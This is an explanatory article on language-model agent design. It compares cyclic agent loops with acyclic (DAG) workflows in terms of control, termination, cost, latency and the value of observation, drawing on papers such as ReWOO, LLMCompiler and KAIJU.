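# What agents lose and gain when workflows are forced to be acyclic

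## What does it mean for an agent's workflow to be acyclic?

A language-model agent is a program that gives a task to a large language model and acts on what the model writes. The model only turns text into text, so it cannot open a file or run a command by itself. It can write a tool call, which is a structured request such as "run the test suite". The ordinary software around the model, called the harness, carries out the request. The harness also supplies the tools, keeps the state of the work, and determines when to call the model and when to stop.

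Most agents work in a loop, where the result of each tool call goes back to the model and the model chooses the next call. An acyclic workflow forbids this. Its steps come from a plan or a fixed pipeline and run only forward, and the run ends after the last step. The main appeal is greater control over what the agent does. *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (Wei, 2026) objects that in an ordinary loop the model alone decides whether to retry, skip or replan after a failure, with no limit on the number of attempts. The worry about acyclic workflows is that an agent that cannot go back cannot correct itself. Both points depend on exactly what is forbidden, and engineers use "acyclic" for quite different restrictions.

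### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from its instructions, the list of tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a tool call or a final message. If it returns a tool call, the harness executes it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. A final message ends the cycle. Each new prompt contains the entire previous one, so the model has its full history until that history nears the limit of what it can read in one call. The harness then replaces the history with a shorter version.

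Anthropic's documentation for its Agent SDK, a kit for building on the coding agent Claude Code, follows one small job through this loop. A user asks for a fix to the failing tests in a file called auth.ts. In the first turn the model calls for the test suite, and three tests fail. In the next it reads the source file and the test file. Then it edits the source and runs the tests again, and all three pass. In the last turn it writes a one-line report and requests nothing more. (A turn here is one pass through the loop. Bolin uses the word for everything between a user's message and the final reply, so turn counts from the two companies do not compare.)

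No programmer specified that the tests should run first or again after the edit. If the tests had failed again, the model would have received the failure message and could have reread the file or tried another edit. That possibility makes the design cyclic, whether or not a particular run uses it.

### Directed acyclic graphs

A workflow can be drawn as a graph, with a point for each step and an arrow from one step to another wherever the second may follow the first. The graph is a directed acyclic graph, or DAG, if no path leads from a step back to itself. An arrow that returns control to an earlier step, or to the same one, is called a back edge, and a single back edge makes the graph cyclic.

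Software can quickly check whether a workflow is acyclic. Kahn's algorithm, which Wei would run on every plan before execution, repeatedly removes a step that has no remaining arrows pointing into it. If it removes every step, the workflow can run in the order of removal. If steps remain but none can be removed, the graph has a cycle. A run through a DAG visits each step at most once, so it ends if every step does.

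A DAG can still include forks, joins and choices. Wei draws a bug fix as a DAG with two parallel searches, two files to read, an analysis that waits for both, two alternative patches, then the tests, a documentation update and a report. If one patch succeeds, the workflow skips the other. The graph cannot have an arrow from the failed tests back to the analysis.

### One repair, six designs

Suppose that a single test in a program fails and someone wants it to pass.

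In a fixed pipeline, a programmer sets the order of the steps in advance, such as running the test, asking the model where the fault is, asking it for a patch, running the test again and reporting the result. The model fills in the content of the steps but doesn't choose their order. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin et al., 2026) gives the example of Agentless, a bug-fixing system with three stages (localization, repair and validation). If the patch fails its test, a pipeline that can't return to an earlier step can only report the failure.

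The model can also write the whole sequence before anything runs. *AgentOrch* (Liu, Huang et al., 2026) studies a strict version, called global orchestration, for office workflows that span several business applications. The model writes a complete executable workflow before it sees the concrete inputs, and the workflow then runs with no further model calls. For the failing test, the model would have to write the patch before reading the error message. A looser version keeps the planned order of steps but lets one of them call a model to write the patch. *AgentOrch* notes that a prewritten workflow can contain branches and loops ("repeat until the test passes"), so either kind of plan is a DAG only if the planner may not write loops into it.

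A DAG with local retry relaxes the rule a little. Gharzeddine and Saab (2026), in *Complete Cyclic Subtask Graphs for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, define one, which they call DepDAG, by the set of moves open to the agent after each piece of work:

A = Succ(i) ∪ {i} ∪ {⊥}

Here i is the current subtask, Succ(i) is the set of subtasks the graph allows next, and ⊥ is the decision to end the run. A model picks one member of the set after reading the latest results. Suppose the subtasks are "find the fault", "write the patch" and "run the test". The agent may redo the patch several times before moving on, and may run the test twice, but if the test fails, it cannot return to finding the fault. It lacks revisitation, the freedom to go back to an earlier, different subtask.

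An arrow from a step to itself is a cycle, so a workflow that allows local retries is not strictly a DAG. Gharzeddine and Saab claim only that movement between subtasks stays acyclic, and a budget of tool calls guarantees that their runs end. How much a local retry permits also depends on how coarsely the task is divided. If "write the patch" and "run the test" are merged into one subtask, the agent can patch and test repeatedly. If the whole task becomes a single subtask called "fix the test", with retries allowed, the result is an ordinary agent loop.

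A bounded loop is that ordinary loop plus a limit that outside code enforces. Anthropic's SDK lets a developer cap the number of turns or the amount of money spent. A cap of two turns would have stopped the auth.ts job before the edit. Spending can slightly exceed the money cap because the harness checks it only after a response has arrived.

Without the caps, the loop is unbounded and runs until the model replies without a tool call. Anthropic considers this fine for well-scoped tasks but warns that a run can go on for a long time with a prompt like "improve this codebase". In the failing-test example, a sensible model would stop once the test passed, but nothing outside the model makes it stop.

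With recursion, the agent that receives the failing test starts another agent to search for the fault, and that one may start others. Products differ in how much recursion they allow. OpenAI's Codex has a default nesting depth of 1, so the main agent can start children, but they can't start their own. Its documentation warns that a higher setting can lead to repeated fan-out, with each agent launching several more. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, caps the depth and also limits each agent to five active children by default. According to Claude Fast's *Claude Code Nested Subagents*, a third-party blog post, Claude Code's subagents could not start subagents until June 2026 and can now nest five levels deep.

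A cap on depth limits the length of the chain of command but does little to limit the number of agents. If every agent starts b others, down to depth d, the total is 1 + b + b² + … + bᵈ. When b and d are both 5, that is 3,906 agents. A limit on how many children a parent can have active at once doesn't cap the total, because the parent can start a new child whenever an old one finishes. The run is certain to end only if each agent's own loop has a limit as well, or if all the agents share one budget, as they do under the spending cap in Anthropic's SDK.

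| Design | Who chooses the next step | Can observations change it? | What guarantees that the run ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pipeline, no loops | The programmer, in advance | Only through branches the programmer wrote | The finite list of steps |
| Plan made once, no loops | The model, before execution | Only through branches in the plan | The finite plan |
| DAG with local retry | The model, choosing among the current step, its successors and stopping | Yes, except to return to an earlier step | A cap on retries or tool calls |
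| Bounded loop | The model, every turn | Yes | The harness's cap on turns, time or money |
| Unbounded loop | The model, every turn | Yes | Nothing outside the model |
| Recursion | The model in each agent, which may also start more agents | Yes | A depth cap plus a limit on every agent's loop, or one shared budget |

Every guarantee in the last column holds only if each tool call returns. A test that never finishes will stall a pipeline just as it would stall a loop, unless the harness puts a time limit on the call.

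### Open-loop and closed-loop agents

The table's third column corresponds to a distinction from control engineering. Sun, Zhuang and colleagues (2023), in *AdaPlanner*, give it a formal version for language models. Write g for the task and o₁ for what the agent observes at the start. An open-loop agent draws a whole plan of T actions from a distribution

ρ(P₀ | g, o₁)

and carries it out. Nothing that it observes after o₁ enters the formula. *ToolChain* (2023) has an equivalent definition, in which the final output depends on the starting state and the planned actions a₁, …, a_T alone.

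A closed-loop agent also conditions on the history so far, cₜ = (o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, …, oₜ), where each aᵢ is an action it has executed. Sun and colleagues divide closed-loop agents into two types. Implicit closed-loop agents keep the original plan and adjust only the next action, drawn from π(aₜ | g, cₜ, P₀). Explicit closed-loop agents rewrite the rest of the plan, drawing a new one from ρ(Pₜ | g, cₜ, Pₜ₋₁). In the repair job, an implicit agent might open a different file because the planned one does not exist, while an explicit agent might read the error message, conclude that the test itself is wrong, and replan.

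An acyclic workflow can be closed-loop, although the literature's habit of comparing "plans" with "loops" encourages readers to equate acyclic with open-loop. Gharzeddine and Saab have a variant of their DAG without retries, and an agent on such a graph can read the latest result before it picks which forward edge to take. A workflow can also be cyclic and open-loop, though this is less useful. For example, a script might run the same command ten times and ignore the output. Prewritten programs with "if" and "while" fall somewhere between open-loop and closed-loop, since the text of the plan is fixed but its branches react to results. Sun and colleagues classify code-writing methods such as ProgPrompt as implicit closed-loop.

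When a prewritten plan does worse than a loop in an experiment, it has usually lost more than the ability to return to earlier steps. Liu and colleagues note that in their own comparison, the step-by-step agent sees the concrete inputs and every intermediate result, while the planner sees neither. The difference in scores therefore reflects both the missing information and the missing cycles.

### Workflows and agents

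Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, by Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang, draws the best-known division in the field. It uses "workflow" for systems in which predefined code paths direct the models and tools, and "agent" for systems in which the model directs its own process and tool use. Whether code or the model chooses the next step is a separate question from whether the system can return to an earlier step.

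Anthropic's list of workflows includes a cyclic one, the evaluator-optimizer pattern, in which one model call produces a draft, another criticizes it, and the criticism goes back to the first. For the failing test, one call would write a patch and a second would review it, round after round. This is a workflow because the programmer defined the whole path, and it is cyclic because that path includes an edge back to the first call. Willison, in *Building effective agents*, describes Anthropic's sample code as looping until the evaluator approves the draft. If there is no other stopping condition, the end of the run depends on a model's approval, as in an unbounded agent loop.

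Loops are not unusual in workflows. Li and colleagues include retry loops in their definition of a fixed workflow, and *CB-Orchestrator* (2026) describes workflows in general as closed-loop architectures. Many production systems now treat a workflow as a state machine, a set of states with permitted transitions between them. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) cites LangGraph, a widely used framework of this kind, for its "controlled cycles".

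A model can also decide a great deal in a system with no back edge. In Anthropic's orchestrator-workers pattern, a central model chooses the subtasks, hands them to other model calls and merges the results. The resulting graph can be a DAG, even though nobody knew its shape before the run. Anthropic counts this pattern as a workflow. Hugging Face's *Workflow vs. Agent* classifies systems by who controls the next action at run time, because both workflows and agents can loop. By that test, a DAG that a model drafts and software then executes without deviation is a workflow written by an AI, and it becomes agentic once the plan can change during the run. A ban on cycles would not separate workflows from agents, since it would forbid the evaluator-optimizer workflow but let a model choose freely among forward paths.

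### Where a ban can apply

A designer can require the drawn workflow, the code inside a step, or the calls between agents to be acyclic. Making one of these acyclic does not make the others acyclic.

The term "acyclic" usually describes the workflow as drawn. In Gharzeddine and Saab's DAG, a model runs an ordinary loop of tool calls inside each subtask, up to a fixed budget, before the controller considers where to go next. The graph only moves forward, except for retries, but most of the work happens in loops that it doesn't show. A system that "runs as a DAG" can therefore still have loops inside its subtasks.

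The ban also can't cover every loop, because a test runner loops over its tests and a language model produces its reply one token at a time, feeding each token back in to get the next. It makes sense to apply the ban wherever a model's output can trigger another action in the world, which for the repair job means each command and each edit.

Calls between agents can form a cycle that neither agent's own diagram contains. For example, a coding agent asks a reviewing agent to check its patch, and the reviewer finds a fault and calls the coding agent to fix it. The coding agent then asks for another review. Codex's default depth of 1 blocks this chain because the reviewer cannot start another agent. Delegation in Codex is therefore acyclic by default, but nearly everything else is still cyclic, including each agent's own loop.

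### Records and unrolling

Whatever the workflow's design, the record of a finished run contains no cycles, because its steps are ordered in time. Gharzeddine and Saab distinguish a step's identity from its position in the run. In their toy example, an agent plans, searches, searches again and executes. The map of possible steps has an arrow from the search back to itself, while the log has four entries in sequence. Likewise, the auth.ts job runs the same test command in the first and third turns, and these are separate events with different results.

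Requiring a workflow to be acyclic restricts which steps may happen next. An acyclic log is no evidence that a system met this requirement, because even a runaway agent that repeats one command ten thousand times leaves an acyclic log.

The same observation gives a way of turning loops into DAGs. Take a bounded loop, write out its body once for each permitted turn, and point each back edge at the next copy instead of at the original. This is unrolling. With at most two patches allowed, the repair loop becomes

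test → patch → test → patch → test → report

with an extra arrow to the report from each test, for the case in which it passes. The chain has no cycle and does exactly what the loop did, at the price of a graph that grows with the limit. A recursion unrolls in the same way into a tree, if both its depth and its fan-out have limits. An unbounded loop does not unroll into any finite graph, since there is no last copy.

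A bounded loop can therefore be written as an acyclic workflow by copying its steps once for each allowed pass. In practice, designers of acyclic workflows seldom write out the copies. They include a step such as "find the fault" once, so the agent gets one try at it. When an acyclic agent fails at a task that a looping agent completes, this may be partly because it had fewer attempts.

### How common loops are

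Wei surveyed 70 open-source agent projects, as of April 2026, and found that 42 (60%) were agent loops, meaning that they make a single model call per step, let that call determine the action, and have no explicit data structure for scheduling. The rest were driven by external events, built as state machines or explicit graphs, or mixed. Wei selected the projects from 340 repositories by relevance and popularity, and two reviewers classified them with good agreement (κ = 0.84, where 1 is perfect).

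The figure is approximate. Wei concedes that the selection was subjective rather than systematic, and reports that reclassifying a dozen borderline projects would change a category's share by up to ten percentage points. The paper's list of agent-loop projects is headed with a count of 41, and eight of the projects listed there also appear under a second heading.

The share of projects with cycles is probably higher than 60%, though, because the classes describe how a project schedules its work, and none of them means "acyclic". Wei classes Codex as a state machine, while Bolin, who works on it, puts the agent loop at its core. State machines generally allow a return to an earlier state. Even in the explicit-graph class, at least one of the five projects builds on LangGraph, which permits cycles. It is unclear from the survey how many of the 70 projects have no back edge anywhere, but most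 would need to be redesigned if cycles were forbidden in the main execution path.

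## How do acyclic agents run a task, and what do they save?

An acyclic workflow can run on one simple rule, which is to start each step as soon as every step it depends on has finished. Programmers call this topological scheduling. Agent Patterns' *LLM Compiler Agent Pattern*, a guide to an open-source agent library, illustrates it with a request for the average temperature in New York and Los Angeles. A model first turns the request into three steps and lists what each one needs:

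| Step | Action | Needs |
|---|---|---|
| node1 | Look up the weather in New York | Nothing |
| node2 | Look up the weather in Los Angeles | Nothing |
| node3 | Calculate (node1 + node2) / 2 | node1 and node2 |

The scheduler then looks for unfinished steps whose inputs are all available. On its first pass, it finds the two lookups and can run them in parallel. They return 72°F and 85°F. The scheduler replaces the references in node3 with these values, so node3 is ready on the second pass and returns 78.5°F. No steps are left, so the scheduler stops, and a second model call writes the answer for the user.

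Each pass finishes at least one step, so a plan with n steps needs at most n passes. With enough parallel capacity, the tools take only as long as the slowest chain of dependent steps. If node1 and node2 each needed the other's result, neither would ever become ready, and a scheduler that didn't check for this would hang.

### Why data pipelines forbid cycles

Data engineers use the same rule for jobs such as collecting yesterday's sales, cleaning the records and updating a report. In Apache Airflow, a popular open-source scheduler, a task runs by default only when all the tasks it depends on have succeeded, according to the documentation page *Dags*. The *DAG Cycle tester* in Airflow's source code searches each graph for cycles and raises an error if it finds one. The database company MotherDuck explains in its glossary entry *Directed acyclic graph (DAG)* that a cycle has no valid execution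 order, and that it is better to learn this before the run than from a job that never finishes.

The argument depends on what an arrow means. In Airflow, an arrow from A to B means that B can't start until A has finished, so a cycle is a contradiction. In most agent frameworks, the arrow means only that B may run after A, so a cycle is ordinary repetition. An agent can run the tests, edit the file and run the tests again, which would be impossible if the arrows between those two tasks were dependencies.

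Airflow can repeat work without back edges. It can rerun the whole graph every day and retry a failed task a set number of times. A "for" loop in the file that defines the graph can create several copies of a task, which is the unrolling described earlier. But a branching task can only choose among the tasks directly downstream of it.

### Engines that allow cycles

Other general-purpose engines allow cycles. AWS's *Iterate a loop with a Lambda function in Step Functions* shows how to build one in which a counter goes up by one on each pass and a "choice" state either continues the loop or ends it. Temporal, which runs workflows written as ordinary program code, sets no limit on how long they last, but according to its *Events and Event History*, it terminates a run whose log exceeds 51,200 events. Temporal's *Continue-As-New Pattern* explains how to avoid that limit by closing the run and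 starting a new one with a fresh log. The uses it lists include infinite loops that run for months or years.

LangChain built the agent framework LangGraph largely to support cycles. In 2024 it described the main use as "adding cycles to your LLM application" and directed anyone who wanted a plain DAG to a different product. LangChain's current documentation, *Graph API overview*, still covers sequences, branches and loops. A run ends when no step is active and no messages are in transit.

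Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) also supports cycles. Google's *Graph-based agent workflows* describes graphs, prebuilt loop agents, and "dynamic workflows", in which developers write loops and recursion in their own code. When Google announced the version for the Go programming language, it called cycles "first-class" because a completed step can run again.

LangGraph and ADK guard against endless loops in different ways. LangChain's *GRAPH_RECURSION_LIMIT* shows a graph in which step a always leads to b and b always leads back to a. LangGraph accepts this graph but stops it at a maximum number of steps, which the developer can raise, as LangChain's *GraphRecursionError* explains. ADK would not build it, because Google's *Build graph routes for agent workflows* requires every cycle to contain at least one conditional edge, so that the loop can end. The page also warns that "a graph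 cycle is not bounded automatically", and leaves the developer to ensure that the condition is eventually met.

### ReWOO: a plan with blanks in it

An agent that plans everything in advance must refer to results it has not yet seen. *ReWOO* ("reasoning without observation"; Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023) solved this with placeholders. A Planner, a language model, writes the full list of tool calls, and Workers carry them out. A Solver, also a language model, then reads the plan and the results and writes the answer.

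One of the test questions was whether the Speaker of the US House of Representatives in 2023 was older than the previous year's. A plan for it could look like this:

```
#E1 = SearchDocument[Who is Speaker of the House in 2023?]
#E2 = Google[Speaker of the House in 2022]
#E3 = Google[How old is #E1?]
#E4 = Google[How old is #E2?]
#E5 = Calculator[#E3 - #E4]
```

When the first search returns a name, the software puts it wherever #E1 appears. A step can refer only to earlier steps, so the plan can't contain a cycle. Results can change the inputs of later steps but can't add, remove or reorder steps.

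The saving comes from how often the model has to read the same text. Xu and colleagues compared ReWOO with ReAct, the standard agent loop, in which the model writes a short piece of reasoning before each tool call. Let C, S and Q be the lengths in tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) of the instructions, the worked examples and the question. Suppose that each of k steps adds about m tokens of reasoning, action and result. Xu and colleagues' formulas then simplify to

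loop: k(C + S + Q) + m·k(k − 1)/2

ReWOO: 2C + S + 2Q + m·k

The last term grows faster for the loop because every prompt repeats the full history. With 5 steps, it is 10m for the loop and 5m for ReWOO. With 20 steps, it is 190m and 20m. (Many providers now discount input that repeats the start of an earlier request, so a loop's bill grows more slowly than its token count.)

ReWOO used 64% fewer tokens than ReAct and was slightly more accurate when both were tested with GPT-3.5 on six public question-answering and reasoning benchmarks. Xu and colleagues report an average gain of 4.4 percentage points, but the scores in their results table give an average of 2.6. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia article, ReWOO used 1,986 tokens per question and scored 42.4%, while ReAct used 9,795 and scored 40.8%.

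ReAct's long prompt inflates the token saving on HotpotQA. The prompt included six worked examples with long search results, and the harness sent them about five times per question. On StrategyQA, where the prompt had only one example, the saving was 24%.

The accuracy gain is also weak evidence for planning. On TriviaQA, GPT-3.5 with no tools scored 80.6%, well above ReWOO (66.6%) and ReAct (59.4%), so part of ReWOO's lead over ReAct may just be that it lowered the model's accuracy less. In a sample of 100 failed HotpotQA questions per method, 18 of ReAct's runs and none of ReWOO's had hit the model's limit of 4,096 tokens, which is far below the limits of current models.

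The same sample showed the drawback of planning before seeing any tool results. Unhelpful results contributed to 29 of ReWOO's failures and 20 of ReAct's. A typical bad plan was to look up a person on Wikipedia and then extract an age that the article did not contain. However, ReWOO coped better when Xu and colleagues made every tool reply "No evidence found", losing 29.2 points while ReAct lost all of its 40.8.

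Planning ahead saves nothing when the plan has to cover every possibility. If the task is to find a vase in a room full of drawers and cabinets, the Planner must include a search of every one, whereas a loop can stop once it finds a vase. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that such a plan is as long as the loop would be in the worst case.

### LLMCompiler: parallel calls and a way back

ReWOO cuts the number of model calls but runs its tools one after another. *An LLM Compiler for Parallel Function Calling* (Kim, Moon and colleagues, 2023) added parallel execution. In its example, the question is how much Microsoft's market value would have to rise to exceed Apple's. A planner model writes two searches, labelled $1 and $2, and a calculation that uses both results. A task-fetching unit, a simple queue with no model in it, fills in each task's inputs once they exist and sends the task to an executor,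 which runs the tasks it receives in parallel. The first tasks can start while the planner is still writing the later ones, which made the system up to 1.3 times faster on one benchmark.

When all the tasks finish, LLMCompiler either answers or sends the results back to the planner for a new plan. That return is a back edge, so although each plan is a DAG, the whole system is a loop that produces one DAG per turn.

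One of the tests, the Game of 24, needed the back edge. The player must combine four numbers to make 24. The system proposes partial solutions, scores them and keeps the best, then plans another round if none has reached 24. A single fixed graph would not work, because each round's plan depends on which candidates survived the last one. Running as a cyclic system with GPT-4, LLMCompiler solved 75% of 100 games in an average of 84 seconds, about three times as fast as Tree-of-Thoughts, a sequential search method that solved 74% in 241 seconds.

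On three question-answering benchmarks, Kim and colleagues compared LLMCompiler with ReAct and with a feature that OpenAI had just released, which lets a model in an ordinary loop request several tool calls in one turn:

| Benchmark | Method | Accuracy | Seconds per question | Cost per 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | ReAct, one call at a time | 62% | 7.1 | $5.00 |
| | Loop with parallel calls | 62% | 4.4 | $2.66 |
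| | LLMCompiler | 62% | 4.0 | $1.47 |
| Movie Recommendation | ReAct, one call at a time | 72% | 20.5 | $20.46 |
| | Loop with parallel calls | 77% | 7.4 | $6.14 |
| | LLMCompiler | 77% | 5.5 | $3.04 |
| ParallelQA | ReAct, one call at a time | 89% | 35.9 | $480 |
| | Loop with parallel calls | 87% | 19.3 | $260 |
| | LLMCompiler | 89% | 16.7 | $103 |

LLMCompiler was up to 3.7 times faster and 6.7 times cheaper than ReAct, and people usually cite the work for these results. The middle rows are more informative about cycles because they show a loop that makes parallel calls without a plan. Across the benchmarks, this loop saved 85% to 87% as much time as LLMCompiler and 58% to 82% as much money. Kim and colleagues attribute part of the remaining gap to the shorter worked examples in their planner's prompt, which have nothing to do with graphs. On ParallelQA, where the questions have several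 layers of dependencies, the loop also needed about three model calls where LLMCompiler needed one plan.

LLMCompiler was slower than ReAct on WebShop, a simulated shopping site. With GPT-3.5, it took 10.5 seconds per task compared with ReAct's 6.0, mainly because of the planning call. But it bought the right item 48% of the time, compared with 20% for ReAct, because it opened all ten items in the search results, while ReAct tended to choose one too early. A loop with instructions to open all ten could probably have closed much of the accuracy gap.

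### Where the time goes

Suppose that a question needs three independent lookups of 4 seconds each, and that every model call takes 2 seconds. A loop that makes one call at a time alternates between the model and the tool:

2 + 4 + 2 + 4 + 2 + 4 + 2 = 20 seconds

A DAG needs one call to plan, runs the lookups together and needs one call to answer:

2 + 4 + 2 = 8 seconds

In a loop that allows several tool calls per turn, the model can also issue all three lookups at once, read the results and answer in 8 seconds. The 12 seconds saved come from parallelism, and the loop can carry on if a lookup fails.

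When lookups depend on each other, planning ahead starts to save time beyond what parallelism saves. Suppose there are d layers of three lookups, and each layer needs the results of the one before. The parallel loop and the DAG both call the model at the start and the end, but the loop also calls it between layers. The loop therefore takes 4d + 2(d + 1) seconds, and the DAG takes 4d + 4. With five layers, a one-at-a-time loop needs 92 seconds, a parallel loop 32 and a DAG 24. Most of the improvement still comes from parallelism, and the last 8 seconds come from the four model calls that the DAG skips.

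Those 8 seconds are saved by not asking the model what to do between layers. A prewritten script with a "while" loop would skip the same calls, so the saving doesn't strictly depend on the absence of cycles. The example also favors the DAG because it assumes that a long plan takes no longer to write than a single request and that the plan is right the first time.

### What more recent work reports

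Parallel tool calls are now a normal feature of agent loops. *W&D* (2026), a study of research agents, points out that they let one piece of reasoning cover several calls, which reduces turns, tokens and waiting time. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark set in simulated environments that change while the agent works, ran the same tasks with and without parallel calls. On its "Execution" tasks, GPT-5 at a low reasoning setting finished 435 seconds sooner on average and used 5,109 fewer tokens with parallel calls, without any fixed plan. However, *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) says that parallel calls only partly remove the loop's speed disadvantage.

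The closest recent comparison comes from Guerin and Guerin (2026), in *KAIJU*. They ran 40 queries through a ReAct loop with parallel calls and through three versions of a planned DAG. The versions differ in how often a model reviews the results and may add steps: after every batch of N results, between layers of the graph, or after every single result. These are the average times in seconds:

| Queries (10 of each) | Loop with parallel calls | DAG, review after N results | DAG, review between layers | DAG, review after every result |
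|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 3.6 | 3.9 | 4.6 | 5.1 |
| Targeted | 11.3 | 6.3 | 14.9 | 17.8 |
| Complex | 28.9 | 9.5 | 18.9 | 33.5 |
| Computational | 43.7 | 25.2 | 30.7 | 45.5 |

The fastest DAG was clearly faster than the loop on everything except simple queries, and it made 3.8 model calls per computational query, compared with the loop's 8.6. The loop also did not finish two of the ten computational queries, while every DAG version finished all ten. But the DAG with the most frequent reviews was slower than the loop in every category. How often the system stops to call a model seems to matter more than whether it structures its work as a DAG.

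The comparison has a confound that favors the DAGs, which used GPT-4.1 to plan and the smaller, cheaper GPT-4.1-mini to review, while the loop used GPT-4.1 for everything. Guerin and Guerin argue that this is a real benefit of separating planning from execution, since a loop can't easily hand half of its conversation to a smaller model. They may be right, but the difference in times then reflects the smaller model as well as the different structure.

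These DAGs also grow during the run. In one example, a user asks for a check of a computer's disk usage, open ports and known security flaws, among other things. The planner produced a single step, and the system found and added what was missing over three rounds of review. The run took 41.8 seconds, compared with 64.5 for the loop. No step ever runs twice, but because the system keeps adding new ones, it is in effect unrolling a loop. A run ends when the system judges during a review that it has enough evidence, or when it runs out of budget or time.

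Adding a plan to the loop, rather than replacing the loop with one, uses more tokens and model time. *Prefix Executability* (2026) used airline and retail tasks to test a method that writes, validates and revises a plan, then has a loop carry it out. With GPT-5.4, the method used 14% more tokens and 46% more model time than plain ReAct. With Llama-4 Maverick, it used 7% more tokens and 8% more model time.

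### What acyclicity itself provides

Parallelism aside, a DAG makes a run more predictable, most clearly because the maximum number of steps can be worked out from the graph. If a plan has n steps and the harness allows r retries of each, there can be at most n(1 + r) executions, so a ten-step plan with two retries per step can't exceed 30. A cap on a loop also sets a maximum, but someone has to guess a suitable number, and LangGraph raises an error when a run reaches its cap, possibly leaving the work unfinished.

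This benefit disappears if the graph can widen during the run. For example, LangGraph's Send function starts one worker for each item on a list, and the list's length may be unknown until an earlier step produces it. This needs no back edge, but nobody can state the maximum beforehand. The same is true of a step that contains an agent loop without a cap.

A developer can also estimate the cost of a list of steps in advance by adding up the price of each step and allowing for retries. Loops are harder to price because the number of turns is uncertain and each turn costs more than the last. Guerin and Guerin estimate that a loop that makes 7 tool calls with results of about 1,000 tokens sends the model roughly 63,000 tokens in total, and one that makes 18 calls sends 250,000. If a loop is capped at 20 turns but usually finishes in 4, its worst-case cost is a poor estimate of what it will usually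 cost.

Restarting after a crash is also simpler. Each step of a DAG finishes once and its result never changes, so the harness only has to store the results. After a crash, it reloads them and runs whatever steps are ready, as usual. In a cyclic workflow, a record that the tests have run is ambiguous, because they may have run before the latest edit. The harness therefore also has to save the workflow's current state and position.

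LangGraph does this too, so cyclic workflows can also restart. It saves a checkpoint after each round of steps and resumes at the interrupted step without repeating earlier ones. Neither cyclic nor acyclic workflows solve the harder problem of a crash in the middle of a step. The step runs again from the beginning, and LangChain warns that any effects it had on the outside world before the interruption will be repeated. For example, an email the step had already sent would be sent again.

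Finally, a person or a program can inspect the whole plan before anything runs. The plan for the Speaker question shows which tools the agent will use, in what order, and where each result will go. A reviewer could reject it for containing a forbidden tool, and the security designs discussed later are based on this kind of check. But the reviewer can't see the values, so a step such as "send #E3 to #E4" doesn't show the message or the recipient. A drawn workflow with cycles can also be inspected in advance, but it doesn't show how many times each step will run. A free agent loop has no plan, so a reviewer can inspect only the next action.

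These benefits apply to one plan at a time. When LLMCompiler replans, the new plan needs its own inspection and cost estimate. Unless something limits the number of plans, the run as a whole has no upper bound.

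## What can a loop do in principle that an acyclic plan cannot?

An object lies in one of four rooms, each equally likely, and an agent has to fetch it. If the agent must fix its route in advance and can't react to what it sees, the route has to include all four rooms. An agent that stops when it finds the object makes 1, 2, 3 or 4 visits with equal probability, so on average it makes

(1 + 2 + 3 + 4) / 4 = 2.5 visits

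With n rooms, the fixed route takes n visits and the search takes (n + 1)/2 on average, so the search saves a little under half of the visits.

Observation is far more useful when each result narrows down what to try next. Suppose one of 1,024 successive changes to a program broke a test. An agent that chooses all its test runs in advance has to test the program after each of the first 1,023 changes to be sure of finding the one that broke it. If the agent can read each result before choosing the next run, it needs only 10 runs, because it can test the middle version, rule out half the remaining changes, and repeat.

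Neither of these better strategies needs a cycle. The room search is a chain of four visits with an exit after each, and the fault search is a tree ten levels deep. Both gains come from observation, which an acyclic graph with branches allows.

### How much observation can be worth

Optimization researchers measure the value of observation with the adaptivity gap. For a given type of problem, this is the worst-case ratio between what the best strategy achieves with observation and what the best one achieves without it. *Maximizing Stochastic Monotone Submodular Functions* (2009) puts the gap at e/(e − 1), about 1.58, for choosing a set of items whose uncertain benefits overlap, such as sensors that may not work. The best fixed choice therefore achieves at least 63% of what is possible with observation. Some other problems have no such guarantee. According to *Adaptive Submodularity* (2010),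 the gap can grow in proportion to the size of the problem when the aim is to cover a list of requirements with as few unreliable items as possible.

A few observations can capture much of the benefit. Barak and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Stochastic Knapsack*, consider a robot that collects samples on a single battery charge. Each sample has a known value but uses a random amount of energy, and if the battery runs out, the robot loses everything. They proved that checking the battery gauge once can multiply the expected value the robot collects by up to 1.69, compared with a plan that never checks. If the robot checks after every sample, the largest possible factor is between 2 and 8.47. They point out that each prompt to a language model also takes time and money, and that the extra benefit of repeated follow-up is often small.

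### Planning with and without observation

Planning researchers call a plan conformant if it has to work without any observation, and contingent if it can branch on what the agent observes. *Causal Belief Decomposition for Planning with Sensing* (Bonet and Geffner, 2019) defines conformant planning as reaching a goal with certainty despite uncertainty about the starting situation or the effects of actions. Contingent planning adds a model of which observations are possible in which states. In both, the planner tracks a belief, the set of states that are still possible. In the room problem, the belief starts as {1, 2, 3, 4}, and finding the first room empty reduces it to {2, 3, 4}.

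*Reasoning and Planning with Sensing Actions, Incomplete Information, and Static Causal Laws* notes that some problems have a contingent solution but no conformant one. *Replanning in Domains with Partial Information and Sensing Actions* (Brafman and Shani, 2014) gives an example in a small game where an agent has to cross a 4 × 4 grid to the top-right corner. It can enter that corner only from the two adjacent squares, one of which contains a monster. The rules let the agent move only into safe squares, so no fixed route is certain to work. If it can first smell for the monster from several other squares, it can work out which way is safe.

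*Optimal Limited Contingency Planning* (2012) studies the intermediate cases, in which a plan may have k branch points. Setting k = 0 gives conformant planning.

The open-loop agents described earlier are not conformant planners in this strict sense. *Large Language Models for Planning* (Cao, Men and colleagues, 2025) formulates open-loop planning as picking the sequence of actions that the model rates as most probable from the starting state. That sequence is not guaranteed to work in every state the agent might actually be in.

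### Copying a loop without a cycle

A contingent plan can do anything that a loop of limited length can do. Brafman and Shani define such a plan as a tree in which each node is an action, with one branch for every observation that may follow it. Suppose that each action has 3 possible results and the loop may run for 10 steps. The tree then has

3¹⁰ = 59,049 endings

and 29,524 actions leading to them. With 20 steps it has about 3.5 billion endings, while the loop is no longer than before.

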